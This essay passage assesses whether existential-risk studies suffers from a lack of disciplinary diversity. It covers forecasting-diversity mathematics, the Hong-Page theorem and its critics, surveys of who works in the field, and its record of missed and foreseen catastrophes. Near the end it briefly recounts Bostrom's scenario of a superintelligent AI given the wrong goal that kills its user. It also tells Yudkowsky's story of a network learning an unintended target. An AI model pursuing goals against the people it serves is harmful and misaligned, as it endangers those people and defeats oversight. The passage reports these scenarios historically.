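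The same arithmetic roughly shows how much new colleagues could help. Suppose their errors are unrelated to the existing staff's, but resemble one another as much as the existing staff's errors do.

| Group of twenty | Variance of the average error | Worth in independent forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Twenty similar people | 0.62σ² | 1.6 |
| Nineteen similar people and one outsider | 0.56σ² | 1.8 |
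| Ten from each of two backgrounds | 0.32σ² | 3.1 |
| Twenty independent people | 0.05σ² | 20 |

One outsider barely changes the average, but replacing half the group with ten outsiders nearly doubles the group's value. The mixed group would keep its advantage until the newcomers' individual squared errors were almost three times as large as those of the people they replaced.

These figures favour the critics, because they were calculated as if people with different backgrounds made independent errors. Two researchers with different degrees may read the same reports, talk every day and apply to the same foundation for money. Their errors might then be almost as correlated as if they had studied together. The value of 0.6 is also only an illustration. Estimating the real correlation would take many questions that the field's researchers had answered separately and whose correct answers later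 became known.

The formula also leaves out consistent bias. If all the forecasters tend to be too low by *b*, this adds *b*² to their expected squared error, and adding more people with the same bias won't reduce it. A blind spot about politics would probably look more like this than like random errors that happen to coincide. *When is a crowd wise?* (2014) allows for both biased and correlated judges in its model of group accuracy. It also uses squared error, but notes that another measure, such as average absolute error, could change the conclusions.

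Members of a group can share an error for reasons unrelated to their training. *On the efficacy of the wisdom of crowds to forecast economic indicators* (2022) cites three experiments in which people estimated the number of candies in a jar, the length of a paper strip and the number of pages in a book. The average guess was off by 16.5% for the candies, 1.8% for the strip and 28.4% for the pages. The best individual guesses were off by only 0.9%, 0.4% and 2%, but nobody could have known in advance which guesses to trust. Academic discipline probably didn't cause the error about the book, and it may not be the cause when a group of philosophers is wrong in the same direction.

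### The Hong-Page theorem

The result on which Cremer and Kemp rely is a different one, which Hong and Page published in 2004 and summed up as "diversity trumps ability". It is about working on a problem together. Imagine a finite list of possible solutions, each with a certain value. A problem-solver is a rule that takes any solution on the list and either keeps it or replaces it with another. Hong and Page make these assumptions:

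- All solvers agree on the value of every solution, and exactly one solution is best.
- No solver ever replaces a solution with a worse one, and using the same solver twice achieves no more than using it once.
- Every solver, working alone, fails to reach the best solution from at least one starting point.
- For every solution except the best, at least one solver in the pool will replace it.
- One solver does better on average than any other.
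- Solvers in a group take turns until none of them can change the solution.
- There are unlimited copies of each solver.

Hong and Page conclude that, with probability one, there are group sizes for which a randomly drawn group outperforms an equally large group of the best individual solvers from a larger random draw.

Romaniega gives an example with four solutions, which have values of ¼, ½, ¾ and 1. Solver A replaces the first with the second and the third with the fourth. Solver B only replaces the second with the third, and solver C only replaces the first with the second. A does best on average. But if a hundred copies of A start from the first solution, they reach the second and stop. If A works with B, they go on to the third and then the fourth. Romaniega says that no group without A can beat A in this example. This seems to be a mistake, since B and C together average 13/16 and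 A alone averages only ¾.

In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), the mathematician Abigail Thompson argued that Hong and Page's theorem is little more than a restatement of its assumptions. She imagined six solvers, one for each face of a die. A group chosen by fifty throws almost certainly includes all six. If the die is thrown 10,000 times and the fifty best results are picked, they are almost certainly all copies of the single best solver. The theorem assumes that all the solvers together always succeed, that the best one alone sometimes fails, and that copies of it add nothing. The random group therefore wins because it contains the best solver and all the others.

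Page had used the theorem to give practical advice, for example that an employer hiring two hundred people from thousands of smart applicants should look for difference instead of ranking them by ability. Thompson replied that this would only follow if the employer could clone the applicants and wanted a staff far larger than the original pool. Real people also divide up work, so ten of them probably wouldn't paint the same wall ten times, as Thompson said ten copies of one algorithm would.

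She also found a mistake in Hong and Page's theorem, which does not rule out ties between solutions. If two solutions are equally good, one solver may swap the first for the second and another may swap it back, so neither solution leaves every solver stuck, but the group gets no closer to the best one. Daniel Kuehn answered in 2017 that a simple tie-breaking rule would fix this. Romaniega objects that the rule would only choose between the two equal solutions, and no solver in Thompson's example knows how to get from either to the best. Assuming that some solver can always make an improvement does repair the theorem, but it makes the conclusion even more obvious.

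### Diversity or randomness

Hong and Page's paper also contained a computer simulation, and the critics have a weaker case against it. The task was to find the highest of 2,000 values arranged in a circle. Each solver was an ordered list of three different step lengths between 1 and 20, such as 12, 4, 13. It checked the value at each step length ahead in turn, moved whenever it found a higher one, and stopped when none of the three steps led to a higher value. Ten of the 6,840 possible solvers, chosen at random, did better as a team than the ten with the best individual scores.

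Thompson reproduced the result but thought that randomness explained it. Computer scientists have known for decades that random choices can improve an algorithm. Hong and Page had measured the diversity of two solvers by counting the positions where their lists differed. Thompson built teams with the highest possible diversity on this measure, and they did worse than the median of 200 random teams. She also argued that one could just as well call the measure "hostility" and conclude that employers should hire people who hate each other.

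The philosopher Daniel Singer defended the original interpretation in 2019, arguing that the answer depends on how one measures diversity. The teams that Thompson prints support him. On Hong and Page's measure, the random team scores only slightly higher than the team of top performers, 131 against 120 out of a possible 135. But the top performers use only 10 of the 20 step lengths between them, while the random team uses 19. A team gets stuck only where all of its members' steps fail, so the random team had nearly twice as many ways to escape. (Ten random solvers would use about 16 step lengths on average, so this team was unusually varied.) A team can also score the maximum of 135 with only ten step lengths, which shows how poorly the measure captures this variety. Thompson doesn't list the members of her most "diverse" teams, so it is unclear whether they did badly because they used few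 step lengths.

The simulation therefore gives some support to the idea that a group benefits when its members use a wider range of methods. But the values in Thompson's version were random, so a solver that did well on them had not learned anything about the subject. In a real field, an expert's knowledge of one problem often helps with the next. In 2019, Patrick Grim, Singer and colleagues varied how random the problem was and found that the advantage of diverse teams depended on the degree of randomness. They warned against applying the result too widely.

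Romaniega proves a theorem with the opposite conclusion, in which a group of similar people outperforms a much more varied one. The theorem assumes that the similar people never make a solution worse. It also assumes that one member of the varied group makes a single mistake, and that this group stops working on the problem if two members keep reversing each other's changes. The theorem is no less contrived than Hong and Page's, and is useful mainly for showing how much the result depends on assumptions about mistakes and disagreements.

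### From problem-solving to democracy and forecasting

Hélène Landemore, a political theorist, uses the Hong-Page theorem in her argument for democracy. She reasons that including more people brings in more ways of thinking, and that under plausible conditions this makes an inclusive group better at decisions than a small group of abler people. She favours choosing representatives by lottery, as long as citizens are competent enough on average. Romaniega replies that more people may also bring in more bad ideas, and that Landemore assumes discussion will weed those out. Political opponents also disagree about what a good outcome is, while the solvers in the theorem all value solutions the same way. In *Existential Risk and Equal Political Liberty*, Porter and Gibbons doubt that democracy always minimizes existential risk.

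Cremer and Kemp conclude that existential-risk studies is elitist. They use Landemore's definition of an elite, a group with decision-making power that a random draw from the population would be unlikely to produce. By this definition, the field would still be elitist if economists and political scientists replaced half its philosophers. Making the field's academics more varied is a different goal from making them more like the public, and an argument for one may not support the other.

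The theorem doesn't support Cremer and Kemp's argument that a more diverse field would make more accurate predictions. It assumes that solvers can recognise the value of what they're searching for once they have it. But as Cremer and Kemp themselves point out, nobody knows how to check an estimate like Ord's one in six, so if a colleague changed it to one in sixty, nobody could tell whether that was an improvement. The assumption of shared values is an even more awkward problem, because Cremer and Kemp want the field to recruit people with different values, and the theorem doesn't cover such a group.

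They would have done better to use the formula for correlated errors. It applies to forecasts, allows for everyone being wrong, and yields the definite result that a group gains when its members' errors are less alike. They would still have to show that the field's errors are closely correlated and that people from other disciplines would make different ones.

### Teams of mixed background

Evidence from real teams is less encouraging than the models. Psychologists have two theories about how differences in education and work experience affect a team, and both could be true at once. One is that members with different backgrounds bring more information to a task, so the team does better. The other is that people sort their colleagues into "us" and "them", which makes it harder to cooperate.

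A meta-analysis combined 2,638 effect sizes from 615 reports in several languages. Its methods were registered in advance, which makes it harder to choose an analysis for its results. Demographic, job-related and cognitive diversity each had a positive average correlation with team performance of less than 0.1. The correlations were somewhat higher for complex or creative tasks, which include most research, but few were large under any conditions.

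If the correlation were exactly 0.1 and both quantities followed a bell curve, the more diverse of two randomly chosen teams would perform better about 53% of the time, and diversity would account for 1% of the variation in performance. An organisation that hired for variety and expected much better results would probably be disappointed. According to *Synergy from diversity* (2020), leaders often assume that the benefits will come automatically once they have recruited a diverse workforce.

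The averages don't settle the matter for existential-risk studies. They include many kinds of performance, and variety may help forecasting more than it helps most work. Members of a forecasting team can also avoid much of the friction by writing down their estimates separately and then averaging them, which people who run a company together can't do. And a correlation across teams doesn't show what would happen if one particular team changed its membership, especially if that team was unusually uniform.

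The meta-analysis shows why it matters to distinguish people's disciplines from how they think. Academic discipline is a form of job-related diversity, along with work experience and a person's role in an organisation. Cognitive diversity is variety in how people represent and approach a problem. An economist and a philosopher may both calculate expected values, and counting degrees would miss that they use the same method. It would also miss the difference between two political scientists who disagree about whether states can ever trust one another, and who may then make very different forecasts about an arms race.

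Some differences in thinking don't come from academic training. Wells-Jensen and Beard argue in *We Have to Include Everyone* that leaving existential risk to "the most able" would be a terrible mistake, because disabled and marginalised people have a lot to contribute to managing risks. Someone who uses a wheelchair may notice weaknesses in an evacuation plan that an engineer and a sociologist both overlook. This is a plausible case for including people with other experiences, but it doesn't show whether the field needs more economists.

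### Finding questions that nobody has asked

All of these models assume that someone has already asked the question. The diversity prediction theorem applies only to forecasts that people have made, and even in the Hong-Page theorem, the best solution is among the options from the start. Twenty perfectly independent forecasters could have estimated the chance of a super-eruption very well without considering a moderate eruption beside a bundle of submarine cables. Pooling forecasts can reduce misestimates, and it may correct underweighting if people rank the same list of dangers, but it can't correct the omission of a danger nobody considered.

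Researchers at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk have looked for missing questions by *horizon scanning*. Each participant proposes issues that others may have overlooked. The participants score the proposals separately, drop the weakest, discuss the rest and score them again. A scan of bioengineering published in 2017 began with 70 issues and ended with 20. They chose issues that were just emerging, could have worldwide effects and were little known outside bioengineering. Kemp led another scan in 2020 with a larger and more international group of 38 people. Their final 20 included political issues, such as the regulation of genomic data and the growth of philanthropic funding, as well as crops for a changing climate and gene drives in agriculture.

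Cremer and Kemp mention a similar exercise under the World Health Organization's science division. Its participants raised the possible use of bioregulators (substances that control processes in the body) in delivering biological weapons, and the use of deep learning to identify new pathogens.

So mixed panels do ask political questions about technology. That is encouraging for the critics, but neither bioengineering scan had a comparison group. A panel of only biologists might also have listed the regulation of genomic data, since biologists have to comply with it. A fair test would give a mixed panel and a uniform one the same instructions, then check years later which had listed more of the developments that turned out to matter.

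Scoring can also undo some of the benefit. For example, if twenty people rate issues from 0 to 100, a political scientist might give one issue 100 while the other nineteen, who have never heard of it, give it 30. Its average is 33.5, so it ranks below a familiar issue that everyone rates at 40. The panel no longer omits the issue, but still underweights it. The political scientist can try to change people's minds in the discussion between the two rounds, but success depends on how well they argue and whether their colleagues listen.

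*What could go wrong?*, part of a continuing review of research on societal collapse, collects lists of catastrophes from groups of experts with different backgrounds. The lists sometimes focus on quite different kinds of events, as one would expect if background affects which questions people ask. They may also differ because each group had a different assignment. A body that asks for a list of threats to the economy will get different answers from one that asks what could kill everyone, even if the same people write both lists.

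A researcher can also search for gaps systematically. *Classifying global catastrophic risks* (2018) presents a scheme that a mixed Cambridge team, including Wintle and Weitzdörfer, designed partly to reveal gaps in knowledge. A user who goes through its categories one by one may find a combination that nobody has studied. One person could do this alone, but they would have to know that most of the world's data travels through submarine cables before thinking to ask what a volcano might do to those cables.

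## Counts and surveys of who works in the field

Critics of existential-risk studies have described the people in the field without counting them. Cremer and Kemp wrote that analytic moral philosophers dominate its highest levels but gave no figures, and *Doing EA Better* described a caricatured member called Sam. The closest thing to a census is a count of publications, which is better evidence of what researchers write about than of which disciplines they trained in.

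### Publications

Jehn, Engler and colleagues (2025), in *The state of global catastrophic risk research*, searched OpenAlex, a free catalogue of scholarly work, in July 2024 and found 3,437 documents that mentioned "global catastrophic risk" or "existential risk". They grouped these by *bibliographic coupling*, which treats two documents as similar if they cite many of the same works. A shared reference counts for less if many other documents cite it, so two papers that both cite an obscure study of seaweed farming count as more similar than two that both cite a widely cited work by Bostrom.

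After clusters of unrelated papers were removed, such as medical papers in which the "existential risk" was a patient's illness, 1,105 documents remained in ten clusters: foundations, artificial intelligence, climate change, governance, pandemics, transhumanism, food security and resilience, risk management, reasoning about risk, and emerging biotechnologies. The number of documents published each year rose from about ten in 2010 to more than 150 in 2023. In a typical year, about a quarter of them are about AI.

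Governance made up a larger share of the literature between 2000 and 2010 than it has since, and the share has fallen steadily. This decline is only weak support for the critics, because the early share came from very few papers. If three of ten papers were about governance in one year and fifteen of 150 in a later one, the share would fall from 30% to 10% while the number of governance papers rose fivefold.

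The cluster's name is also misleading. Its most common subject is solar geoengineering, and it includes the 2008 volume edited by Bostrom and Ćirković. Much of the field's writing about politics is in other clusters. Papers on military AI and on races between AI developers are in the AI cluster, those on climate and national security are in the climate cluster, and Jehn and colleagues describe the pandemics cluster as mostly about pandemic governance. So the cluster's falling share doesn't show that researchers lost interest in politics.

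Nuclear war has no cluster of its own. Researchers had been studying it for decades before existential-risk studies existed, and they mostly cite one another, so few of their papers are connected to the rest of the literature. Asteroids and ecological collapse have no cluster either, and asteroids are hardly a political subject, so a missing cluster may not mean that the field neglects politics. The gap on great-power war is harder to defend. Some papers on nuclear war and climate change discuss conflict, but Jehn and colleagues found none that explicitly treated great-power war as a global catastrophic risk, even though the field could have used political scientists' large literature on it.

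Diplomats seem to have different priorities. Jehn and colleagues cite a study by Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson, which found that 69% of the mentions of existential hazards in the United Nations digital library were about nuclear war. People's backgrounds could explain this difference by directing their attention, but so could the institution's work. The United Nations has dealt with nuclear weapons since it was founded, and a philosopher who worked there would probably write about them too.

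About 60% of the publications come from the United States and the United Kingdom. Men make up about 75% of the authors, according to software that guesses gender from first names, and all ten of the most prolific authors are men. Seth Baum and David Denkenberger have published the most. In the clusters on foundations and on food security, a small group of people wrote most of the papers.

The people who publish most are not necessarily the most influential. The field's most prominent works, by citations and OpenAlex's relevance scores, are Bostrom's 2002 paper, the 2008 volume and Ord's *The Precipice*. Jehn and colleagues therefore name Bostrom, Ord and Ćirković as probably its most influential researchers, though they warn that nobody has a good measure of influence. Bostrom and Ord are philosophers, and Ćirković is a physicist. This gives some support to Cremer and Kemp's remark about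 the highest levels, even though philosophers are a minority of the field's researchers.

Jehn and colleagues did not collect data on anyone's training. A political scientist who writes about AI will tend to cite other papers about AI, and so appear in the same cluster as the computer scientists. Jehn and colleagues do say that the field has its roots in philosophy and the sciences, but they offer this as an explanation for the shortage of women, not as a count.

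Their search also missed many relevant people. A good deal of technical work on AI safety appears only on internet forums, which OpenAlex doesn't cover. Economists can be missing because they use different terms. The Stern Review of 2006 and a 2009 paper by Martin Weitzman both dealt with catastrophic climate change, but neither is in the dataset. The dataset does include some economists, such as Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, who modelled how governments should regulate a transformative technology. About half of the original documents, including Cremer and Kemp's paper, had no link to the main group, either because they cited different works or because OpenAlex had faulty reference lists.

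Kemp wrote the count with eight others, several of whom work for organisations in the field. They want the field to become more diverse, and they decided by majority which clusters were relevant, but they published their data and code so that others can check their work. Open Philanthropy paid for the study. Cremer's colleagues had feared that criticism would cost them its funding, but at least in this case the foundation supported a project involving one of the critics.

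### What people studied

Surveys are more direct, because respondents report their own degrees, but the best-known ones cover effective altruists in general, most of whom are not existential-risk researchers. In 2018, Rethink Priorities found that the most common subjects were computer science, mathematics and philosophy, in that order. A year later, 1,916 people answered the same question for Rethink Charity's *EA Survey 2019 Series*. Computer science and mathematics still led, but economics rose to third and philosophy fell to fifth. The change means little, since economics had been only one response behind philosophy in 2018.

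So the degrees that *Doing EA Better* gave Sam were roughly right, and the movement had many economists. In both years, most respondents had studied science, technology, engineering or mathematics (STEM), which fits the complaint about people close to technology better than the one about philosophers.

Respondents could choose several subjects, so someone with a joint degree in philosophy and economics counts under both. Rethink Charity also reached respondents mainly through effective altruist media, and nobody knows how well those respondents represent the movement.

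Rose (2021), in *Open Phil EA/LT Survey 2020*, reported on a group closer to the field, people who were doing longtermist work or were interested in it. Of these, 68% had studied a STEM subject, or 75% after weighting. Rose did not count economics as STEM, so the other 32% included any economists, as well as any philosophers, lawyers and political scientists, who hadn't also studied a STEM subject. Because Open Philanthropy (Open Phil) chose whom to invite, the survey is a reasonable guide to the people a major funder thought worth asking, but a poor one to everyone who cares about the long-term future.

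People's degrees may not reflect their later work. In Rethink Charity's 2019 survey, 9.8% of respondents reported experience in government and policy, 8.5% in machine learning, and 1% in technical AI safety. A computer scientist who has spent five years in a ministry may know more about how governments behave than a recent politics graduate.

The respondents were much more alike in outlook than in education. In the 2019 survey, 80.7% identified with consequentialism, compared with 23.6% of philosophers in the survey that Cremer and Kemp cited. 72% were on the left or centre left, and just over 3% were on the right or centre right. If most of the movement's economists are also consequentialists, they may have picked up the assumptions that the critics blame on philosophers. These numbers also make Halstead's complaint that advocates of diversity seldom want more conservatives seem fairer.

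### Staff and grants

Evidence about the staff of the main institutes comes mostly from histories and examples, such as the Oxford institute's trouble hiring outside philosophy and the Cambridge team from several disciplines that classified global catastrophes. Neither example shows what an institute's whole staff had studied, and the Cambridge team may have been mixed because its project required it.

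In the 2019 survey, 296 respondents, or 15%, had worked at an effective altruist organisation. Rethink Charity found them demographically similar to the other respondents. This does not show that their degrees were similar, because two groups can have the same average age and share of women while one includes far more philosophers. Many of these organisations also work on global poverty or animal welfare.

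Grants are a better guide to what funders want researchers to study. By 2025, researchers on other risks were complaining that AI took a large share of the field's money. The Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters, which studies how to feed people after a catastrophe and employs some of the field's most prolific authors, was cutting much of its programme for lack of funds. These complaints came from people who were losing funding, and they don't show how grants were divided among causes.

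Even an exact breakdown of funding by topic would not show which disciplines the researchers came from. A foundation that moves a million dollars from food research to AI may be replacing engineers with lawyers who study how to regulate AI. That would narrow the range of topics while adding the disciplinary variety the critics want.

### The authors of the 2008 volume

*Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Ćirković, 2008) includes a biography of every contributor, so we can count disciplines near the field's beginning. The book has 25 chapter authors, excluding the astronomer Martin Rees, who wrote only the foreword. The table lists each author by the highest degree mentioned in their biography, or by their post or area of work if no degree is mentioned.

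| Discipline | Authors | Names |
|---|---|---|
| Physical and earth sciences | 10 | Adams, Allen, Chyba, Ćirković, Dar, Frame, Napier, Rampino, Taylor, Wilczek |
| Economics, law, sociology and security policy | 7 | Ackerman, Caplan, Cirincione, Hanson, Hughes, Posner, Potter |
| Life sciences and medicine | 3 | Kilbourne, Nouri, Wills |
| Engineering and computing | 3 | Haimes, Phoenix, Yudkowsky |
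| Philosophy | 1 | Bostrom |
| Other | 1 | Treder |

People from economics, law, sociology and security policy make up 28% of the authors, and philosophers 4%. Bryan Caplan and Robin Hanson were economists. Richard Posner was a federal judge known for applying economics to law. Gary Ackerman, Joseph Cirincione and William Potter worked on terrorism and nuclear weapons. None of the biographies lists a degree in political science, though Ackerman had a master's in international relations.

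The result depends somewhat on the rule. Posner, Cirincione and Potter are in the second row because of their posts, and without them that row would have four people, or 16%. The astrophysicist Christopher Chyba was also a professor of international affairs and had served on the White House National Security Council staff. David Frame, a physicist, had been an economic and social policy analyst at the New Zealand Treasury. Moving Chyba and Frame into the second row would instead raise it to nine people, or 36%.

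The seven wrote six of the 22 chapters, on apocalyptic movements, public policy toward catastrophe, social collapse, nuclear war, nuclear terrorism and totalitarianism. The simple version of the charge is that the field left out subjects like these. Rees wrote in his foreword that climate science was simple compared with the economics and politics of responding to climate change.

The count still supports a narrower version of the charge, because none of the seven wrote about AI, nanotechnology or biotechnology. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, wrote the chapter on AI, and two members of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology wrote the one on nanotechnology. Chyba and the molecular biologist Ali Nouri did discuss international regulation and research oversight in their chapter on biotechnology. In general, though, technologists wrote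 the chapters on technology while the social scientists wrote about society, and no chapter gave an economist's view of which companies would build advanced AI.

The social scientists were not a random selection either. Hanson and Caplan were in the same department at George Mason University. The sociologist James Hughes was executive director of the World Transhumanist Association, so critics of transhumanism would probably not see him as a corrective.

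An edited volume is also a poor sample of the people who work in a field, because editors look for an expert on each subject and most contributors go back to other work afterwards. Only Bostrom and Peter Taylor gave an affiliation with the Oxford institute, and Taylor had spent 25 years in management consulting and the London insurance market. Bostrom, the philosopher, was one of 25 authors, but he was also one of the two people who decided whom to invite. The book is among the field's most prominent works, but many who cite it may only want its definition of a global catastrophic risk, so the citations don't show how many people read chapters such as Caplan's on totalitarianism.

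### How much the makeup has changed

The field is clearly broader in some respects than it was. All 25 chapter authors in 2008 were men, and 23 of them (92%) worked in the United States or Britain. The corresponding figures from Jehn and colleagues are about 75% and about 60%. The comparison is rough, since the 2008 figures come from a single book and the later ones cover all publications up to mid-2024. Including the early publications probably makes the recent literature look less varied than it is.

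The field's subjects have broadened too. The early literature contained a lot of general and philosophical discussion, and from about 2015 a cluster of work developed on feeding people after a catastrophe. The institute that began in a philosophy faculty has closed, and much of the recent output comes from people elsewhere. The share of philosophers has therefore probably fallen, but the arrival of engineers and natural scientists could explain this as easily as the arrival of economists and political scientists.

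Testing the prediction that misses should change as the field's makeup changes requires knowing the share of people trained in politics, economics or law. The 2008 volume gives a starting figure of about 28%, with a plausible range from 16% to 36%, but there is no comparable figure for 2025 or 2026. Looking up the degrees of a random sample of recent authors from the public dataset would provide one. With 100 authors and a true share near 28%, the estimate would usually be within about nine percentage points of the truth, which is precise enough to detect a doubling but not a rise of a few points.

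Without such a count, nobody can tell whether the field has changed enough to test the prediction. The change at Oxford is easier to use because the governance programme dates it to 2017 and shows its direction, toward political science. Researchers could compare work on AI governance from before and after that date, as long as they account for the interest in politics that preceded the programme.

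## The historical record of misses and hits

If disciplinary makeup causes blind spots, the field's misses should cluster in politics and economics. Testing this requires a rule for what counts as a miss, because almost any surprise looks neglected once everyone is talking about it. For each development, the rule asks:

- what the field had published beforehand
- whether researchers left the question out, ranked it too low or answered it wrongly
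- whether the main cause was political, economic or technical (which includes natural hazards such as viruses)
- whether specialists in the subject saw it coming

The main evidence of what the field had published comes from Bostrom's 2002 paper, the 2008 volume *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a survey from the same year, and Ord's *The Precipice* (2020). A development counts as a hit if one of these works gave it serious attention before it happened, and as a miss otherwise. These are only the field's best-known works, so a forgotten paper could overturn some verdicts.

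### Political and economic shocks

The investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed on 15 September 2008, two months after the Oxford institute held a conference on global catastrophic risks. *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) reports participants' estimates of the chances of eight kinds of disaster before 2100, none of them financial. Participants could add others, and their suggestions ranged from totalitarian world government to "bad crisis management", but Sandberg and Bostrom list no financial crisis among them. Bostrom and Ćirković's 2008 volume came closer. It included a World Economic Forum estimate, based on the views of business leaders, economists and academics, of a 10–20% chance that a fall in asset prices would cost more than a trillion dollars in the next ten years. But the book had no chapter on the subject, so it gave the risk too little weight.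 A few economists, including Raghuram Rajan in 2005, had warned about the financial system, but most had not.

The field overlooked social media's effects on politics. In the 2008 volume and among the conference participants, worries about computers were mostly about attacks and breakdowns, not about networks that work as intended and change what voters read. Some legal and media scholars saw the risk earlier. In 2001 the lawyer Cass Sunstein warned that the internet could let people hear only opinions they already shared. How much the field missed is uncertain, though, because experiments on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 American election found that changing people's feeds for three months hardly changed their political attitudes.

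In 2016 Britain voted to leave the European Union and the United States elected Donald Trump. Democracy was also weakening in countries such as Hungary and Turkey. In the 2008 volume's chapter on dictatorship, the economist Bryan Caplan thought Europe might be as unified as the United States within a century, and that a global culture was already diluting national identities. Britain's vote didn't refute a forecast that covered a century, but he gave no attention to elected leaders who weaken democracy from within. Political scientists had been writing about such leaders for years, though few expected both results in 2016. The World Economic Forum's respondents, who were largely the kind of people the critics want the field to recruit, had put the chance of a costly "retrenchment from globalization" within ten years at only 1–5%.

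Before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the field had given too little weight to large-scale conventional war, and had partly admitted this. Bostrom and Ćirković wrote in a footnote that the subject deserved its own chapter but was "only covered in passing" in their book. They did warn that relations between the United States and Russia could worsen until a crisis set off a nuclear war. American and British intelligence agencies publicly predicted the invasion, while many scholars and European governments doubted it. The political scientist John Mearsheimer argued in 1993 that Ukraine should keep its nuclear weapons to deter a Russian attack. He belongs to the neorealist school, whose assumptions Cremer and Kemp thought were already too common in the field.

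### The collapse of FTX

FTX went bankrupt in November 2022, after Sam Bankman-Fried lent its customers' money to his trading firm, Alameda Research. Existential-risk researchers lost the money they had expected from the Future Fund. A court later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud.

Cremer had a better claim than most to have foreseen trouble in effective altruism. She knew the movement from the inside. *The good delusion* (2022), a magazine feature, recounts how a German weekly presented her at 22 as a model convert. In May 2022, six months before FTX collapsed, she said on a podcast that the movement had "a great hunger for and blindness to power". She was warning about how the movement treated powerful people and did not predict fraud at FTX. She quoted the remark in *How effective altruists ignored risk* (2023), her essay for Vox, and called for a humbler and less centralised movement.

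Cremer thought it ironic that people obsessed with improbable disasters had chosen "ignorance over due diligence" when allegations against Bankman-Fried were apparently easy to find. A commenter in a forum thread on *How effective altruists ignored risk* replied that anyone who knew tomorrow's share prices could avoid every loss on the stock market. That reply would be fair if nobody could reasonably have known more about FTX, but *How could we have avoided this*, a post written after the collapse, lists several things that people did know. About half of Alameda's staff had left at once, Bankman-Fried's fortune made up a very large share of the movement's wealth, and one member had pointed out the risk to the movement's reputation six months earlier.

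Such lists of warning signs are easier to write afterwards. To judge how well the signs predict failure, one would also need to know how often they appear at companies that turn out to be sound. A simpler approach would have been to look at how other exchanges had fared. In 2013 the computer scientists Tyler Moore and Nicolas Christin found that 18 of the 40 Bitcoin exchanges they studied had closed. Anyone planning to spend a crypto fortune over many years should have allowed for a substantial chance of losing it, and doing so required no training in political science or economics.

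Professional investors missed the fraud too. *Is the effective altruism movement in trouble?*, from the Georgetown Institute for the Study of Markets and Ethics (GISME), notes that Bankman-Fried's altruistic image helped attract investment, and that one of his descriptions of his approach to crypto sounded rather like a Ponzi scheme. Outside critics were focused on other issues. Weeks before the collapse, MIT Technology Review's *Inside effective altruism* (2022) objected to the Future Fund's priorities, complaining that it spent money on "theoretical menaces" from science fiction.

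People who blamed effective altruism disagreed about which of its features was at fault. Daily Nous' *FTX, Moral Philosophy, Public Philosophy* (2022) asked whether moral philosophers had something to learn, since Peter Singer, Ord and MacAskill had shaped the movement. Cremer, according to a reader's summary in a thread posted by Griffes (2023), did not think that longtermism or utilitarianism was the main cause of what Bankman-Fried did. The journalist Dylan Matthews, in a passage quoted with approval in *Reflections on Vox's "How effective altruism let SBF happen"*, blamed an immature culture that distrusted established institutions and their safeguards. Cowen wrote in *A simple point about existential risk* (2022), on his blog Marginal Revolution, that "the humanities remain underrated", because hubris and human frailty lie behind many dangers. This advice about disciplines is awkward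 for the critics, because philosophy is one of the humanities and Cowen, an economist, did not ask for more economists.

Cowen's inference from the Future Fund to existential risk in general is weak, because judging whether one businessman is honest takes different knowledge from predicting a pandemic. FTX's collapse is better evidence of whether the field's leaders questioned people they depended on. That matters for AI governance, where researchers may also have to judge companies that employ or fund their friends.

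### Technical misses

The critics' cases leave out mistakes about technology, such as the importance the field once gave to molecular nanotechnology, which would build objects atom by atom using millions of tiny machines. Others shared the concern behind Bostrom's 2002 ranking. Six years later, the median respondent at the Oxford conference gave nanotechnology weapons a 5% chance of causing human extinction before 2100, equal to the figure for superintelligent AI and higher than the 4% for all wars combined.

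In the 2008 volume, Phoenix and Treder's *Nanotechnology as global catastrophic risk* describes hypothetical factories that could make cheap weapons and more factories. Phoenix and Treder feared that even individuals might eventually be able to kill every unprotected person. The chemist and Nobel laureate Richard Smalley had argued by 2003 that such machines could not work as advertised. Nobody had built such a factory by 2008, and nobody has since. The survey's deadline is 2100, so the respondents could still be right, but they seem to have misjudged which dangers were most pressing.

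Social connections may explain the mistake better than degrees do. In a note on Foresight Institute's *Paper Analyzes Human Extinction Scenarios*, Bostrom wrote that his 2002 paper grew out of a talk at a Foresight gathering. The institute's co-founder, Eric Drexler, was the best-known advocate of molecular nanotechnology, and Bostrom was writing partly for people who already believed it was coming. A chemist from outside that circle might have helped, but a political scientist probably wouldn't have known whether nanotechnological machines could work.

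The field also failed to foresee the route that AI took. In 2002 Bostrom imagined programmers giving a superintelligent machine the wrong goal. When someone asks it to solve a mathematical problem, it turns the solar system into a calculating device and kills that person. He also considered that people might scan human brains and run them on computers, perhaps before anyone built a human-level AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky's chapter in the 2008 volume was about a system that might suddenly become vastly more intelligent than people, and how to build the right goals into it first.

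Companies instead trained large neural networks to predict text, then trained them further to follow instructions. The systems improved over several years while the public used them. Bostrom and Ćirković had written that with superintelligence, as Yudkowsky imagined it, people might be "completely safe or altogether doomed", with little in between. The survey's median estimates were consistent with that view, since respondents gave AI a 5% chance of killing a billion people and the same chance of killing everyone. Language models brought many smaller problems first, such as fraud and help with hacking.

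Yudkowsky did anticipate part of the difficulty. In his chapter, he tells the possibly apocryphal story of a neural network that seemed to recognise tanks in photographs but had learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones. Modern developers face the same problem when a trained system learns something other than what they intended. Few machine-learning researchers expected text prediction to produce such capable systems either, so having more computer scientists in existential-risk studies might not have prevented the miss.

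### Warnings that came in time

The field had warned about pandemics well before Covid-19. In *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), Bostrom and Ćirković called pandemic disease "indisputably one of the biggest global catastrophic risks" and explained that a contagious disease could reach almost every part of the world within days or weeks. The virologist Edwin Kilbourne wrote the book's chapter on pandemics.

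In the survey, the median chance of a natural pandemic that would kill at least a million people before 2100 was 60%. Covid-19 killed several times that many, so if the virus had a natural origin, it was an event that respondents thought more likely than not. But their estimate was too low even on what people knew at the time. Four pandemics in the twentieth century had killed at least a million people: the influenzas of 1918, 1957 and 1968, and AIDS. If such pandemics arrive independently at a rate of four per century, the chance of at least one in the 91.5 years from the conference to 2100 is

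1 − e^(−0.04 × 91.5) ≈ 97%

The respondents' estimate of 60% corresponds to one such pandemic per century, a quarter of the historical rate. They may have paid most attention to diseases that could end humanity, since they gave engineered pandemics a 2% chance of causing extinction and natural ones only 0.05%.

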